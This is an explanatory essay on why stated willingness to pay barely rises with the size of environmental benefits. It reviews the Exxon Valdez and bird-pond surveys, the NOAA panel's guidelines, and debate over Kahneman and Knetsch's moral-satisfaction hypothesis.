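# Why willingness to pay barely rises with the size of the benefit: moral satisfaction, warm glow and survey validity

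## How surveys put a price on things nobody buys

Contingent valuation is a survey method that economists use to put a money value on goods without a market price, such as a clean lake or a population of wild birds. Respondents learn about a policy that would protect the good, then answer a question about what they would pay for it. Governments use the answers to weigh the costs of a project or regulation against its benefits. A well-known weakness of the method is that the sums people name often hardly rise with the size of the benefit. In the best-known case, a 1992 survey, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Economists and psychologists still disagree about why.

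Regulators can use surveys to weigh costs against benefits that have no market price. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would make oil companies cover the waste ponds in which ducks drown. The companies can estimate the cost of the covers, but the ducks have no market price. Leaving them out of the analysis in effect values them at zero, while banning the ponds at any cost treats their value as unlimited. Carson's *Contingent Valuation* (2012) presents surveys as a way to avoid both extremes. Carson, one of the method's leading defenders, points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency used such surveys to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act.

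Economists can estimate some of the value of ducks from what hunters and birdwatchers spend on trips to see them. But people who never plan to visit Alaska may still care that wild birds survive there. The economist John Krutilla argued in 1967 that policymakers who ignored this kind of concern would preserve too little. Economists use the terms "existence value", "passive-use value" and "nonuse value" for the value people place on something they never expect to use or see. Nonuse value doesn't show up in travel spending, so economists have to measure it by asking people.

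What economists ask for is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain a good. In the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter that this organisation of mostly rich countries wrote for policy analysts, the matching formal idea is the payment that leaves someone exactly as well off as before the change. Write M for income, Q₀ for the present state of the environment and Q₁ for the improved one. Willingness to pay is then the sum W that satisfies

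u(M − W, Q₁) = u(M, Q₀)

where u measures how well off the person is. At any price below W the person gains from the deal, and at any price above it the person would rather keep the money. Nothing in the definition depends on the person's motive, a point that matters a good deal once the argument turns to people who pay for the pleasure of helping.

### The wording of the question

In *Constructing markets*, a history of the method, Banzhaf (2016) traces the first real application to Robert Davis, a Harvard doctoral student who interviewed visitors to the Maine woods in the early 1960s. Davis asked whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more, and raised or lowered the amount until the answer changed. In 1974 Alan Randall and two colleagues used the same bidding procedure to value the clearer views that would follow from controls on a power plant, a good that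 nobody could buy separately. They also had to tell people how they would pay, which economists call the payment vehicle. They tried a sales tax and a higher electricity bill.

The choice of payment vehicle affects the answers. If a survey describes a voluntary donation, respondents may hold back in the hope that others will pay, so most modern studies describe a tax. The vehicle also has to be believable, because a respondent who thinks the money would never be collected, or would be wasted, is not answering the question the researcher meant to ask.

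The simplest valuation question is open-ended: "What is the most your household would pay for this programme?" The researcher then averages the answers. In a yes-or-no format, the interviewer names a price, say $30, and asks whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost the household that much. The answer shows only whether the respondent's limit is above or below $30. To find the full range of limits, researchers ask different random groups about different prices and record how the share of yes votes falls as the price rises.

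*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), written by expert advisers to a US government agency, gave two reasons to distrust the open-ended version. People almost never have to put a dollar figure on a public good, so trivial details of the scenario may sway them. And a respondent who takes the question seriously will notice that a large number is "a costless way to make a point". In principle, a yes-or-no vote on a stated price removes that temptation, because respondents have no reason to misreport whether they would pay, say, $30. But Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard found signs that respondents take the stated price as a hint about what the good is worth, in which case their answers partly reflect the price the researcher chose.

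### Two lakes

An invented example shows what a flat response looks like. A region has two polluted lakes, North Lake and South Lake, of similar size and beauty. Researchers interview three random groups. The first group hears only about a plan to clean North Lake and would pay $40 on average. The second hears about a plan to clean both lakes and would pay $43. The third would also pay $43 for both lakes and, when asked how much of that is for North Lake, says $20.

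Comparing the first two groups is a scope test, which checks whether people would pay more for a larger amount of the same good. If the gap between $40 and $43 is no bigger than chance would produce, the survey fails the test. People value North Lake at $40 when they consider it alone but, in the third group, at $20 when they consider it as part of a package. Whether a cleanup costing $30 per household appears worthwhile therefore depends on how the researcher set up the question. Economists call both patterns the embedding effect, which has caused some confusion. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, separates them into scope test failures and "embedded value inconsistencies".

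Neither pattern alone shows that people are irrational. A family that wants one clean lake to swim in may have little use for a second. After paying for South Lake, it also has less money and a good substitute for North Lake, so Carson would expect a lower figure for North Lake. The dispute is over how much lower it should be. The fall from $40 for the first lake to $3 for the second is very steep, and Arrow and colleagues thought it usually unreasonable to suppose that the value of additional amounts drops so abruptly. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, define the embedding effect as a similarity between answers "that theory suggests (and sometimes requires) be different". Theory only suggests a difference between the two lakes, and the stricter adding-up test is meant for cases where theory requires one.

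The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported in 1986 that people said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. At the time, this mainly worried specialists in environmental economics.

### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Scientists estimated that the oil killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds. US law allowed the state and federal governments to sue on the public's behalf for damage to natural resources. Because few people visited the Sound, the size of the claim depended on nonuse value. One estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at about $4 million. Later in 1989, in Ohio v. Department of the Interior, a federal appeals court held that the public could be compensated for nonuse losses.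 It also rejected an official ranking that had placed contingent valuation, the only method that could measure those losses, last among the methods for assessing damage. Technical questions about survey design might now be worth billions of dollars to one side or the other.

The State of Alaska paid for a major survey of the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) later described in full in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. The team spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using focus groups and four pilot surveys. For the final version, interviewers visited a national sample of households and spent about 40 minutes with each respondent. They explained what the spill had done, then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through Prince William Sound for ten years. Households would pay through a one-time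 federal tax. The team had considered having them pay through higher oil prices instead, but petrol prices were unstable because Iraq had just invaded Kuwait. Neither the interviewers nor the respondents knew who was paying for the survey. When asked to guess, 42 per cent of respondents named Exxon or the oil companies.

At a price of $10, 67 per cent voted for the plan, compared with 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. Interviewers then named a second price, higher for those who had said yes and lower for the others. From both answers, the team estimated that the median household would pay about $30. This estimate is cautious, because a bare majority had said yes to $60 on the first question, and the team acknowledged that second answers tend to pull estimates down. Multiplying the median by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. The mean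 was higher because a minority would pay a great deal, and using it would have given between $4.9 billion and $7.2 billion, depending on the statistical model.

Every respondent to the Alaska survey valued the same spill, and only the price varied between versions, so the survey had no ordinary scope test of whether willingness to pay rises with the size of the benefit. Carson and colleagues point instead to respondents who expected the next spill to do more damage than the last, and who were willing to pay more. This is suggestive, but the survey did not assign those expectations. Perhaps people who worry most about oil spills both expect worse ones and are willing to pay more.

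According to Banzhaf, a company in Exxon's position would normally criticise the government's estimate and offer a lower one. Exxon instead spent large sums on research into whether the method could work at all. (Banzhaf discloses that he worked alongside some of the researchers at the time.) Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in North Carolina, and this team ran the bird survey. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition of *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) that its members chose their own topics without pressure or guidance from Exxon. They did know that a judge or jury might one day hear the results, so they kept the questions simple.

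Exxon presented the research it had sponsored at a conference in Washington in March 1992, and the economist Jerry Hausman edited the papers into a book. Carson and Hanemann (2005), who had both worked on the Alaska survey, describe this in *Contingent Valuation* as part of an aggressive public relations campaign by the oil industry. A footnote in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* lists critics who testified to the government on behalf of oil and chemical companies, among them Hausman, Peter Diamond, William Desvousges, McFadden and Kahneman. Portney (1994), in *The Contingent Valuation Debate*, called the battle "spirited (and occasionally mean-spirited)". Because interested parties were behind much of the best-known evidence on both sides, there is good reason to read the questionnaires closely, and both teams made theirs public.

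No court ruled on the Alaska survey. Exxon settled in 1991 for $1 billion in damages and restitution, and had also spent over $2 billion on response and restoration. Carson adds the two amounts and describes a settlement of about $3 billion, close to the survey's figure. But some of the cleanup spending would not have counted as compensation, and the lawyers were bargaining over much besides the survey, so the match is weaker than it looks.

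### The NOAA panel

The dispute continued after the lawsuit ended. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing damage from future spills. NOAA's general counsel appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, with three other economists and the survey researcher Howard Schuman. Solow and Schuman had already commented on the Alaska survey while it was under way, and Arrow had been a commentator at Exxon's conference.

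Nonuse values cannot be checked against behaviour, so Arrow and colleagues, in their report of January 1993, looked at whether survey answers were consistent with one another. They therefore called embedding "perhaps the most important internal argument" against the method's reliability. The panel considered the reply that additional birds or lakes are worth less, but found it hard to reconcile with the large sums people offer for the first small amount. It gave more attention to the reply that careless surveys are to blame. Respondents told of 1,000 or 100,000 deaths in an enormous bird population may see either number as "a certain small environmental harm" and give similar answers.

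The panel's guidelines called for probability samples, in-person interviews where possible, and a yes-or-no vote on a stated price. Respondents were to be reminded that paying would leave them less for other spending and that other, undamaged resources existed. Where a design choice was open, researchers were to take the option that lowered the estimate, because the panel was convinced that hypothetical questions overstate what people would really pay. Survey designers had to show that their results were reliable. The panel would judge findings unreliable if answers showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", though it gave no figure for how much responsiveness was adequate.

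Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey meeting those conditions could produce figures sound enough to serve as "the starting point" when a court works out what a spill has cost the public. They compared the reliability of such surveys to that of market research on new products, and expected judges and juries to argue over the numbers. The critics Diamond and Hausman still concluded the next year that the survey methods then in use were unsuitable both for damage assessment and for weighing the costs and benefits of policy.

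Researchers disagreed about what respondents are doing when they name a sum. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch held that people are buying moral satisfaction, a sense of having done good that a small cause supplies about as well as a large one. The economist James Andreoni had already brought the pleasure of giving into economic theory as "warm glow", a real benefit to the giver that, on Bishop's view, belongs in the total. Several critics seem to have used the term differently, to mean that respondents enjoy naming generous sums because they will never have to pay them. Others take the dollar figure as a measure of how strongly someone feels about birds or oil companies. A related account holds that people judge the whole set by the feeling that one typical member evokes, such as a single oil-soaked bird, so the number of birds doesn't affect their answer. Defenders of the method answer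 that the flat responses came from poor surveys and that better ones find willingness to pay rising with scope. It is also possible that people understood the question and that the extra birds are worth very little to them.

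## The bird survey: similar payments for 2,000 and 200,000 birds

All of these explanations have to account for the answers that Desvousges and colleagues collected from shoppers in Georgia in the spring of 1991. The idea for the survey came after Richard Dunford, an economist on the team, read in a newspaper that more birds had died after landing in ponds of waste oil in the middle of the country than in the Exxon Valdez spill. The ponds were easy to explain and provoked less emotion than a tanker running aground. William Desvousges recalled in 2010 that he had expected the bird survey to pass a scope test and the team's companion survey on oil spills to attract the attention.

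The same recollections cast some doubt on Boyle's statement that Exxon gave the team no guidance. According to Desvousges, Exxon had sent its economists a list of research ideas about nonuse values, and the team bid for several of them. Three of Exxon's people then offered "invaluable guidance and comments" throughout. The team also wrote that Exxon never suggested retracting or reconsidering a finding. Whichever account is more accurate, readers can judge the design from the questionnaires.

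### What the shoppers read

The form opened with general questions about ducks and geese, including whether protecting them was important to the respondent. It then described the more than 250,000 ponds that oil and gas drilling had left in remote parts of Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico. Migrating birds land on the ponds because the region has few wetlands, and the oil makes the birds sink and drown. Respondents read that the federal government was considering a rule requiring owners to cover the ponds with fine wire netting.

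The three versions of the form differed only in the number of birds said to have died in the ponds in 1989 (about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000) and in the percentage this represented of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the Central Flyway, the migration route over the ponds. The forms described these percentages as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" respectively. The actual shares are roughly 0.02, 0.2 and 2.4 per cent. The team included percentages because people in earlier focus groups had tried to work them out themselves. The team invented all three death counts for the experiment. The US Fish and Wildlife Service put the real toll at more than 100,000 a year.

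Oil companies would pass on the cost of the nets, making petrol and most other things more expensive. After reminders about their income, expenses and other uses for the money, respondents wrote down "the most that your household would agree to pay each year in higher prices" for nets that would prevent the deaths.

The team tested drafts on 199 people and changed some of the wording as a result. "Agree to pay" replaced "willing to pay", which had confused people. The form described the ponds as being in "remote and sparsely populated" country because several people had worried that children might fall in. Many people in the focus groups had been guessing what a programme would cost, so the team added a sentence in bold saying that it was important to know how much protecting the birds was worth to the respondent.

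### Who answered, and which answers counted

Recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls, Southlake in Atlanta's southern suburbs and Lakeshore in Gainesville, a more rural area to the north. They took people over 19 who were not full-time students. Each person received one of the three versions at random and filled it in alone, which took 10 to 12 minutes. The team chose Atlanta because it lies outside the Central Flyway, so few shoppers would ever see or hunt these birds and their offers would be mostly nonuse value.

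The recruiters collected 1,205 questionnaires, and the team kept 855. Of the 350 it dropped, 206 contained no usable figure. Another 95 people wrote zero but gave a reason that the team took as a protest, such as that their household should not have to pay. The team also removed 18 answers that exceeded a quarter of the person's income or were otherwise implausibly large, and 31 outliers that had an undue influence on the statistical model.

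The outlier rule treated similar sums differently. The team removed 14 answers of $1,000 from the 20,000-bird group but kept an answer of $1,550 in the 2,000-bird group. However, the screening did not create the flat pattern. The team lists every outlier, and putting them back raises the means to roughly $161 for 2,000 birds, $127 for 20,000 and $133 for 200,000. The mean for 2,000 birds is then the highest because of a handful of very large answers.

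### The answers

| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers kept | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Median payment | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Mean payment | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Adjusted mean, linear model | $59 | $59 | $71 |
| Adjusted mean, log model | $81 | $80 | $123 |
| Mean payment per bird | 4 cents | 0.39 cents | 0.044 cents |

Individual answers varied so much that a gap of $8 or $10 between means is weak evidence of a real difference. Desvousges and colleagues compared each pair of groups with a rank test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than the other's, and with a test of the means that doesn't assume the answers follow a particular distribution. They found no significant difference between any two groups with either test.

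The team then fitted two models that allow for differences between respondents, such as age and whether they had hunted waterfowl. Payment does not depend on income in the linear model, but rises in proportion to it in the log model. The linear model showed no significant differences between the three means. In the log model, the 200,000-bird mean was about $40 above the other two. The authors count both gaps as marginally significant at the lenient 10 per cent level, but the test statistics, 1.30 and 1.26, fall just either side of the usual cutoff of 1.28. The authors put more trust in the linear model because it fitted the answers better, although neither fitted well.

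People tended to offer more if they had hunted waterfowl, had read about waterfowl recently, or agreed that any death of a migratory bird is a serious problem. These differences between respondents were more clearly related to the amounts offered than a hundredfold difference in the number of birds was.

In a footnote, the authors calculate that the gap between the 200,000-bird group and the others would become significant with 700 to 1,000 people in each group, if the linear model's means and spread stayed the same. They describe this as at least doubling the samples, which they put at about 400. But only 264 to 271 people per group entered the models, so the samples would need to be roughly two and a half to four times as large. The lack of a significant difference therefore means that the survey was too small to tell a modest rise from no rise.

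### The price of a bird

The bottom row of the table divides the mean payment by the number of birds. Households would pay 4 cents per bird in the 2,000-bird group and 0.044 cents per bird in the 200,000-bird group, about a ninetieth as much. The mean payment is $8 higher for the additional 198,000 birds, or 0.004 cents for each one, about a thousandth of the payment per bird for the first 2,000.

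Economists usually summarise such a pattern with the scope elasticity, the percentage rise in payment for a one per cent rise in quantity. An elasticity of 1 would mean that payment rises in proportion to the number of birds, and 0 that it does not rise at all. For the smallest and largest groups it is

ln(88 / 80) ÷ ln(200,000 / 2,000) = 0.095 ÷ 4.605 ≈ 0.02

At that rate, doubling the number of birds adds about a dollar to an $80 payment. The adjusted means give somewhat higher elasticities, 0.04 for the linear model and 0.09 for the log model, and even a generous allowance for sampling error leaves the elasticity below 0.2. So payments may have risen slightly with the number of birds, but not nearly in proportion to it.

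Nobody should have expected full proportionality, which would have required the average household in the 200,000-bird group to offer $8,000 a year.

### The oil-spill survey

The companion survey asked 1,607 shoppers in the same malls about oil-spill response centres, again funded through higher prices. One version described local centres at every port, which would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons. The other repeated that description word for word and added regional centres, which would prevent 75 per cent of the damage from larger spills. Respondents also read that large offshore spills can foul miles of shoreline and kill thousands of seabirds.

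The researchers asked roughly half of these shoppers to name a sum, as in the bird survey. The average was $144 for dealing with small spills only and $95 for dealing with all spills. A lower figure for the larger programme is worse for the method than a flat response. Someone might reasonably see little value in extra protection, but it is hard to see why anyone would pay less for a programme that also covers the small spills. The evidence for a real reversal is mixed, however. The median was $50 in both groups, and the rank test, which gives less weight to a few very large answers, found only a borderline difference.

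The remaining respondents said yes or no to a stated price between $10 and $1,000. The pattern of yes votes was statistically the same for both programmes. In the linear model, the mean was $240 for small spills and $354 for all spills, a rise of nearly half, but the margins of error were so wide that the team could not distinguish the increase from zero. Desvousges and colleagues count this as another failure to respond to scope, but the test was too small to give a clear answer. They estimated that it needed samples about three times as large. Carson (1997) made the general point about Kahneman's Ontario lakes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*: "experiments incapable of detecting a 50% difference seem pointless to conduct."

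The yes-or-no format had another problem. At $1,000 a year, 30 per cent of respondents said yes for small spills and 38 per cent for all spills, but only 3 per cent of the people who chose their own figure named $1,000 or more. Like McFadden and Leonard, the authors suspect that respondents took the stated price as a hint. Leaving out everyone who was asked about $1,000 lowered the estimated mean from $212 to $114 for small spills and from $436 to $125 for all spills, which removed nearly all of the apparent rise with scope.

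### Objections to the design

Defenders of the method, Carson among them, blame flat answers on poor surveys, and the bird survey offers them several targets.

The respondents were mall shoppers. Nearly half were in their twenties and about six in ten were men, so they do not represent the American public. Desvousges and colleagues reply that they were comparing groups, not estimating national damages, and that random assignment made the groups alike. This answers part of the objection, because if the size of the benefit mattered to these shoppers, the groups' answers should have differed. But random assignment cannot show that a more typical sample would have answered the same way. For that, Desvousges and colleagues rely on other researchers' telephone surveys, which also produced answers at odds with economic theory.

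Respondents also filled in the form on their own in about 10 minutes, whereas interviewers for the Alaska survey spent about 40 minutes with each person. The authors replied that they knew of no experimental evidence that long interviews would remove the problem, which left the matter open. More than a sixth of the bird respondents gave no usable figure. The authors compare their overall exclusion rate of 29 per cent with about 10 per cent in an interview study of the Grand Canyon and about 40 per cent in a postal survey about an oil spill.

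The NOAA panel later preferred yes-or-no votes to open-ended questions. The team's defence is that the oil-spill survey used both formats and found no significant rise with scope in either. This helps less than it appears to, because the yes-or-no results are weak and the team never tried that format in the bird survey. Still, an open-ended question doesn't disqualify a scope test. In *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) chose one for their scope tests because it gives a figure for each person, although senior members of their team had pioneered the yes-or-no format.

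The percentages are the most serious weakness. A respondent who remembers "much less than 1%" or "less than 1%" will think the loss is tiny in either case, and even "about 2%" hardly sounds like a disaster. Carson calls this mismatch metric bias, where the researcher measures the good in one unit (here birds) while respondents think in another (here the share of the population). The NOAA panel made a similar criticism. Desvousges and colleagues anticipated it and answered that if people's preferences really are flat over this range, surveys are of little use for the many accidents that kill a small share of a population. They chose the three numbers to match real spills of very different sizes.

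The authors set out to show that the answers were invalid, but here they concede that respondents may have given sensible answers to a question that is useless for assessing damages. The percentages don't explain everything, though. If 2,000 deaths are too few to matter, it is puzzling that households offered an average of $80 a year to prevent them.

Another difficulty is that all three groups read about the same ponds and nets, so anyone who offered a fair share of the cost had no reason to name a different sum for a different number of birds. Neither did anyone who offered their usual gift to an environmental charity. The survey team had heard both reasons in its trials and listed them among the explanations respondents could choose for their figure, but it did not exclude any positive answer because of them. David Schkade and John Payne, who ran a parallel study with the same questionnaire,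 also found people using several strategies to arrive at a sum.

In 2010 Boyle added the objection that each respondent saw only one number of birds. Shoppers can compare a small packet with a large one, so Boyle thought the experiment held people to a standard of consistency that markets do not demand. Psychologists call seeing only one option separate evaluation, as opposed to joint evaluation, where people see the options side by side. Boyle's point may well explain why the answers barely differed, but it does not make the figures valid, because a survey that values the damage from a single spill also gives respondents only one number.

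### What the authors said about the cause

Bishop has remarked that the study's own papers never mention warm glow. Neither "warm glow" nor "moral satisfaction" appears in the monograph's eight chapters. The authors do cite the 1992 paper in which Kahneman and Knetsch argued that people buy moral satisfaction, but they cite it for its experimental design and its criticisms of surveys.

The team also collected no evidence on this point. People who named a positive sum could choose among seven printed reasons, none of which concerned the pleasure of helping. One reason was that the figure was "more than my household would actually agree to pay", because the respondent wanted to make sure that the birds got protection. That describes exaggerating to influence policy rather than paying for a good feeling.

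Desvousges and colleagues concluded that answers like these were neither valid nor reliable enough for damage claims. They were less sure why payments stayed flat, and wrote that their study "does not determine the cause of this failure". They did not test whether people were paying for the feeling of having helped, so the survey does not prove that explanation.

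## The claim that people are buying moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch proposed a cause in *Valuing public goods* (1992), published in the same year as the bird survey. Kahneman had put forward an earlier version in the 1980s, when he took the flat payments for Ontario's lakes as a sign that people were expressing ideological values, not economic ones. According to Carson, this idea did not get far with economists, who generally do not ask about motives. The 1992 paper gave it a catchier name, the purchase of moral satisfaction, and supported it with a telephone survey and a follow-up study.

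### Three prices for the same equipment

The survey covered 218 residents of greater Vancouver in three groups. The first group said what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, which included wilderness areas, wildlife, parks, disaster preparation, air and water quality, and industrial waste treatment. They then said how much of that sum should go to preparing for natural disasters, and how much of the disaster money should go to rescue equipment and personnel. The second group said only what they would pay for disaster preparedness and how much of that sum should go to rescue. The third group said what they would pay for rescue equipment and personnel alone.

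| Average payment (median in brackets) | First group, 66 people | Second group, 78 people | Third group, 74 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 ($10) | $152 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 ($1) | $75 ($16) | $123 ($25) |

The top figure in each column is that group's opening answer. A package of seven services, one of those seven, and one part of that one drew similar sums, and the medians did not differ significantly. In the bottom row, the same good drew very different sums. People who considered rescue equipment alone said they would pay $123 on average, while people who reached it at the end of a list said $14. The averages differ ninefold and the medians 25-fold.

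As with the two lakes, equipment costing $50 per household is worth buying by one group's average but not by another's. A government can't simply treat the stand-alone figure as the true one, because every public good belongs to some larger set, and the researcher decides where in the set to begin. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that survey values for public goods are "demonstrably arbitrary".

The averages also suggest where the arbitrariness lies. In both groups that divided up a disaster budget, rescue took 49 per cent of it. People seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how to split the money and no steady idea of how much money there was to split. (The medians are less tidy, at 10 per cent in the first group and 32 per cent in the second.)

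Kahneman and Knetsch ran a similar test with time. They asked some people what they would pay once, and others what they would pay every year for a number of years. People thinking about the total cost should name a much smaller sum for a yearly payment. The yearly sums were not nearly small enough for the totals to match, so people seem to have been thinking of a suitable size for one payment.

### How much the survey can bear

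The economist Kerry Smith, in a comment in the same issue of the journal, objected to the design, as did Glenn Harrison. The second group heard a long description of better disaster preparedness. The first group heard about disasters as one item among seven, and had little reason to think that its package included everything in that description. If so, $136 and $152 are prices for different things, and their failure to rank as the researchers expected is not very surprising. Carson adds that people tend to doubt that paying for vague improvements in everything will achieve much, so a narrow, concrete programme can attract more money than the broad one that is supposed to contain it.

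This objection doesn't apply to the comparison between disaster preparedness and rescue equipment, where the description was specific, but there the answers did move in the expected direction. The average was $152 for preparedness and $123 for rescue, and the median for preparedness was twice the median for rescue. With about 75 people in each group, roughly a quarter of the number in the bird survey, even a doubling of the median was not statistically significant.

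In their reply to Smith, *Contingent valuation and the value of public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) distinguished two kinds of embedding. In regular embedding, people value a good less when it is presented as part of something larger. In perfect embedding, they offer about the same amount whatever the size of the good. Most economists, including Smith, expect regular embedding, as in the case of the two lakes, so they can object only to its size. A fall from $123 to $14 is certainly large. Perfect embedding is the kind that conflicts with economic theory, and the Vancouver survey's evidence for it consists of the first answers from three small groups, one of which may have misunderstood what it was buying.

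Kahneman and Knetsch also restated the Ontario result as a willingness to pay higher taxes to prevent a drop in fish stocks. They gave no statistical test for it, and neither had Kahneman in 1986. Carson took approximate values from Kahneman's original graph and found that the payment for all of Ontario was 50 per cent higher than for the small Muskoka area alone. That is still a small increase for a whole province's lakes, but the 1992 paper's phrase "only slightly higher" understates it.

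### Kemp and Maxwell's longer list

Michael Kemp and Christopher Maxwell found a much larger drop in one of the studies that Exxon sponsored. One group would pay an average of $85 to prevent oil spills in Alaska. Another group started with a broad list of social programmes and narrowed it in steps. *Misleading Quantification*, a summary of the Exxon research that the lawyer Niewijk wrote for a policy magazine, describes those steps. People said how much of their total should go to environmental programmes, then how much of that to wilderness areas, then to problems that humans cause in those areas, then to marine oil spills, and finally to marine oil spills in Alaska. The average for Alaskan spills was $0.29, about a 290th of the first group's figure.

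The procedure accounts for some of this. Someone who keeps a third of the money at each of five steps ends up with 1/243 of the starting sum, though a third seems reasonable at each step. So the 29 cents may reflect how many times the researchers asked people to divide more than how much people care about Alaska. The $85 may also reflect the procedure, since it depended on the researchers not asking about anything else. Kemp and Maxwell's result is good evidence that the starting point matters a great deal.

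This study is weaker evidence for moral satisfaction. Carson leaves it out of his review of scope tests because it varied the order in which people considered goods, not the amount of a good. Arrow and colleagues cited it to support a different worry, that people answer these surveys without thinking about how much money they have for all the causes they might give to. A person who forgot about the other causes would offer $85 for Alaska and cut the figure sharply after a reminder, whether or not giving made them feel good.

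### What the money would be buying

Kahneman and Knetsch argue that answers to these surveys express "a willingness to acquire a sense of moral satisfaction". Someone who agrees to pay for the protection of wildlife feels that they have done their part. That feeling depends on the kind of cause and hardly at all on whether the money would save a few thousand birds or a few hundred thousand, which would explain why the opening answers are so alike. A person who has already pledged money to the environment gets little further satisfaction from deciding how to divide it, which would explain why people value rescue equipment so little at the end of the list. The idea appeals largely because it covers both patterns.

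The claim also fits the pattern of survey answers. Diamond and Hausman pointed out that open-ended surveys typically produce many zeros and a number of sizeable sums, much as most people give nothing to most charities and at least $10 or $20 to the few they support. Niewijk reports that 30 to 40 per cent of answers are zero in many surveys, and that people almost never name a positive sum below $5. If respondents were working out what a small environmental gain was worth to them, some should arrive at 50 cents. Instead, they seem to decide whether to support the cause and then choose a respectable round number. This doesn't show that they are seeking moral satisfaction, since they may avoid naming 50 cents simply because it looks silly.

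Schkade and Payne collected more direct evidence by having people think aloud while answering the bird questionnaire. By Niewijk's account, 17 per cent of them explicitly treated their figure as a gift. "To charities I usually give no more than $20," one person explained. Another 23 per cent assumed the cost was inevitable and tried to work out their share of it, and 20 per cent said they had guessed or made up a number. Later the researchers asked whether people would pay a similar amount for other important issues. About a quarter said no, and the rest were willing to support only 2.9 other issues on average. Charitable giving therefore describes how some respondents reached their figure, though apparently a minority. Others may have wanted the satisfaction without mentioning charity, so these self-reports may understate how common the motive was.

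Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, points out that "moral satisfaction" combines two ideas. One is that respondents misunderstand the question and think they are being asked for a donation. A $20 donation does about $20 worth of good whether the charity is dealing with 2,000 birds or 200,000, so a sensible donor can ignore the total. This explanation doesn't involve feelings. Baron and Joshua Greene tested it by telling people that the size of the programme was fixed, and that it would go ahead if more than half of them were willing to pay at least their fair share of the cost. Willingness to pay did not become more sensitive to size.

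The other idea is that people enjoy taking part, and that their enjoyment depends on the type of cause and the size of the gift. If this is why willingness to pay barely rises with the size of the benefit, answers should respond more to the benefit's size when the question doesn't mention giving. But Baron notes that ratings of a problem's importance, and of support for doing something about it, were also insensitive to quantity. This is some evidence against the explanation, because these ratings don't involve giving.

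### Is it more than a name?

Harrison (1992), in *Valuing public goods with the contingent valuation method*, argued that the hypothesis was empty because it placed "no definite restrictions on observable behavior". Economists assume that people pay for things because they get something out of them. In his view, calling that something moral satisfaction makes no difference unless it rules out behaviour we could otherwise expect to observe. "I call my utility 'jolly'", he wrote, and Kahneman and Knetsch were free to call theirs whatever they liked. Their reply to Smith came out before Harrison's critique and so does not address it.

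Harrison is partly right. A moral motive does not disqualify an answer, because the definition of willingness to pay leaves motives out. But the purpose of the survey also matters. Arrow and colleagues reasoned that the sum people would pay to prevent a spill might include an amount for self-approval. That amount "might be real but not properly compensable", since a spill does not take away anyone's pleasure in having helped to prevent it. Andreoni's warm glow raises the same question about what a survey should count.

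Harrison's charge that the hypothesis is empty is less convincing, because the follow-up study did test it to some extent. Kahneman and Knetsch asked one group of people how much they would pay for various public causes, and another group how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing to them. The causes with higher satisfaction ratings also tended to attract higher payments. If the two rankings had been unrelated, that would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis.

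Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, accepted the result and rejected the inference. The hypothesis is about individuals, each of whom pays for a feeling. The evidence is about averages across many people, and a pattern in averages need not hold for any of the individuals behind them. Nickerson calls this the problem of cross-level inference. An invented example with three people and three causes shows how it can happen:

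| | Wildlife | Parks | Recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's satisfaction, out of 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Ann's payment | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Bob's satisfaction, out of 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Bob's payment | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Carla's satisfaction, out of 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla's payment | $70 | $40 | $10 |
| Average satisfaction | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Average payment | $30 | $20 | $10 |

Average satisfaction and average payment are perfectly correlated across the causes, but none of the three people pays more for the causes that give them more satisfaction. This is because satisfaction varies only for Ann and Bob, while payment varies only for Carla.

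Kahneman later answered this criticism, though for a different set of data. In 1994 he and Ilana Ritov published a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged 37 public issues, such as a threat to the peregrine falcon. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, ranked the issues by average payment and by the average satisfaction people expected from contributing. They report a correlation of 0.84 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. They acknowledge Nickerson's point that a few unusual people with widely varying answers could produce such a result, but say they are satisfied that this did not happen here. They note that it can be checked, for example by putting each person's answers on a common scale.

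That deals with people like Carla, but not with the whole objection. No visitor gave both a payment and a satisfaction rating, so the data cannot show whether the people who expected more satisfaction would also pay more.

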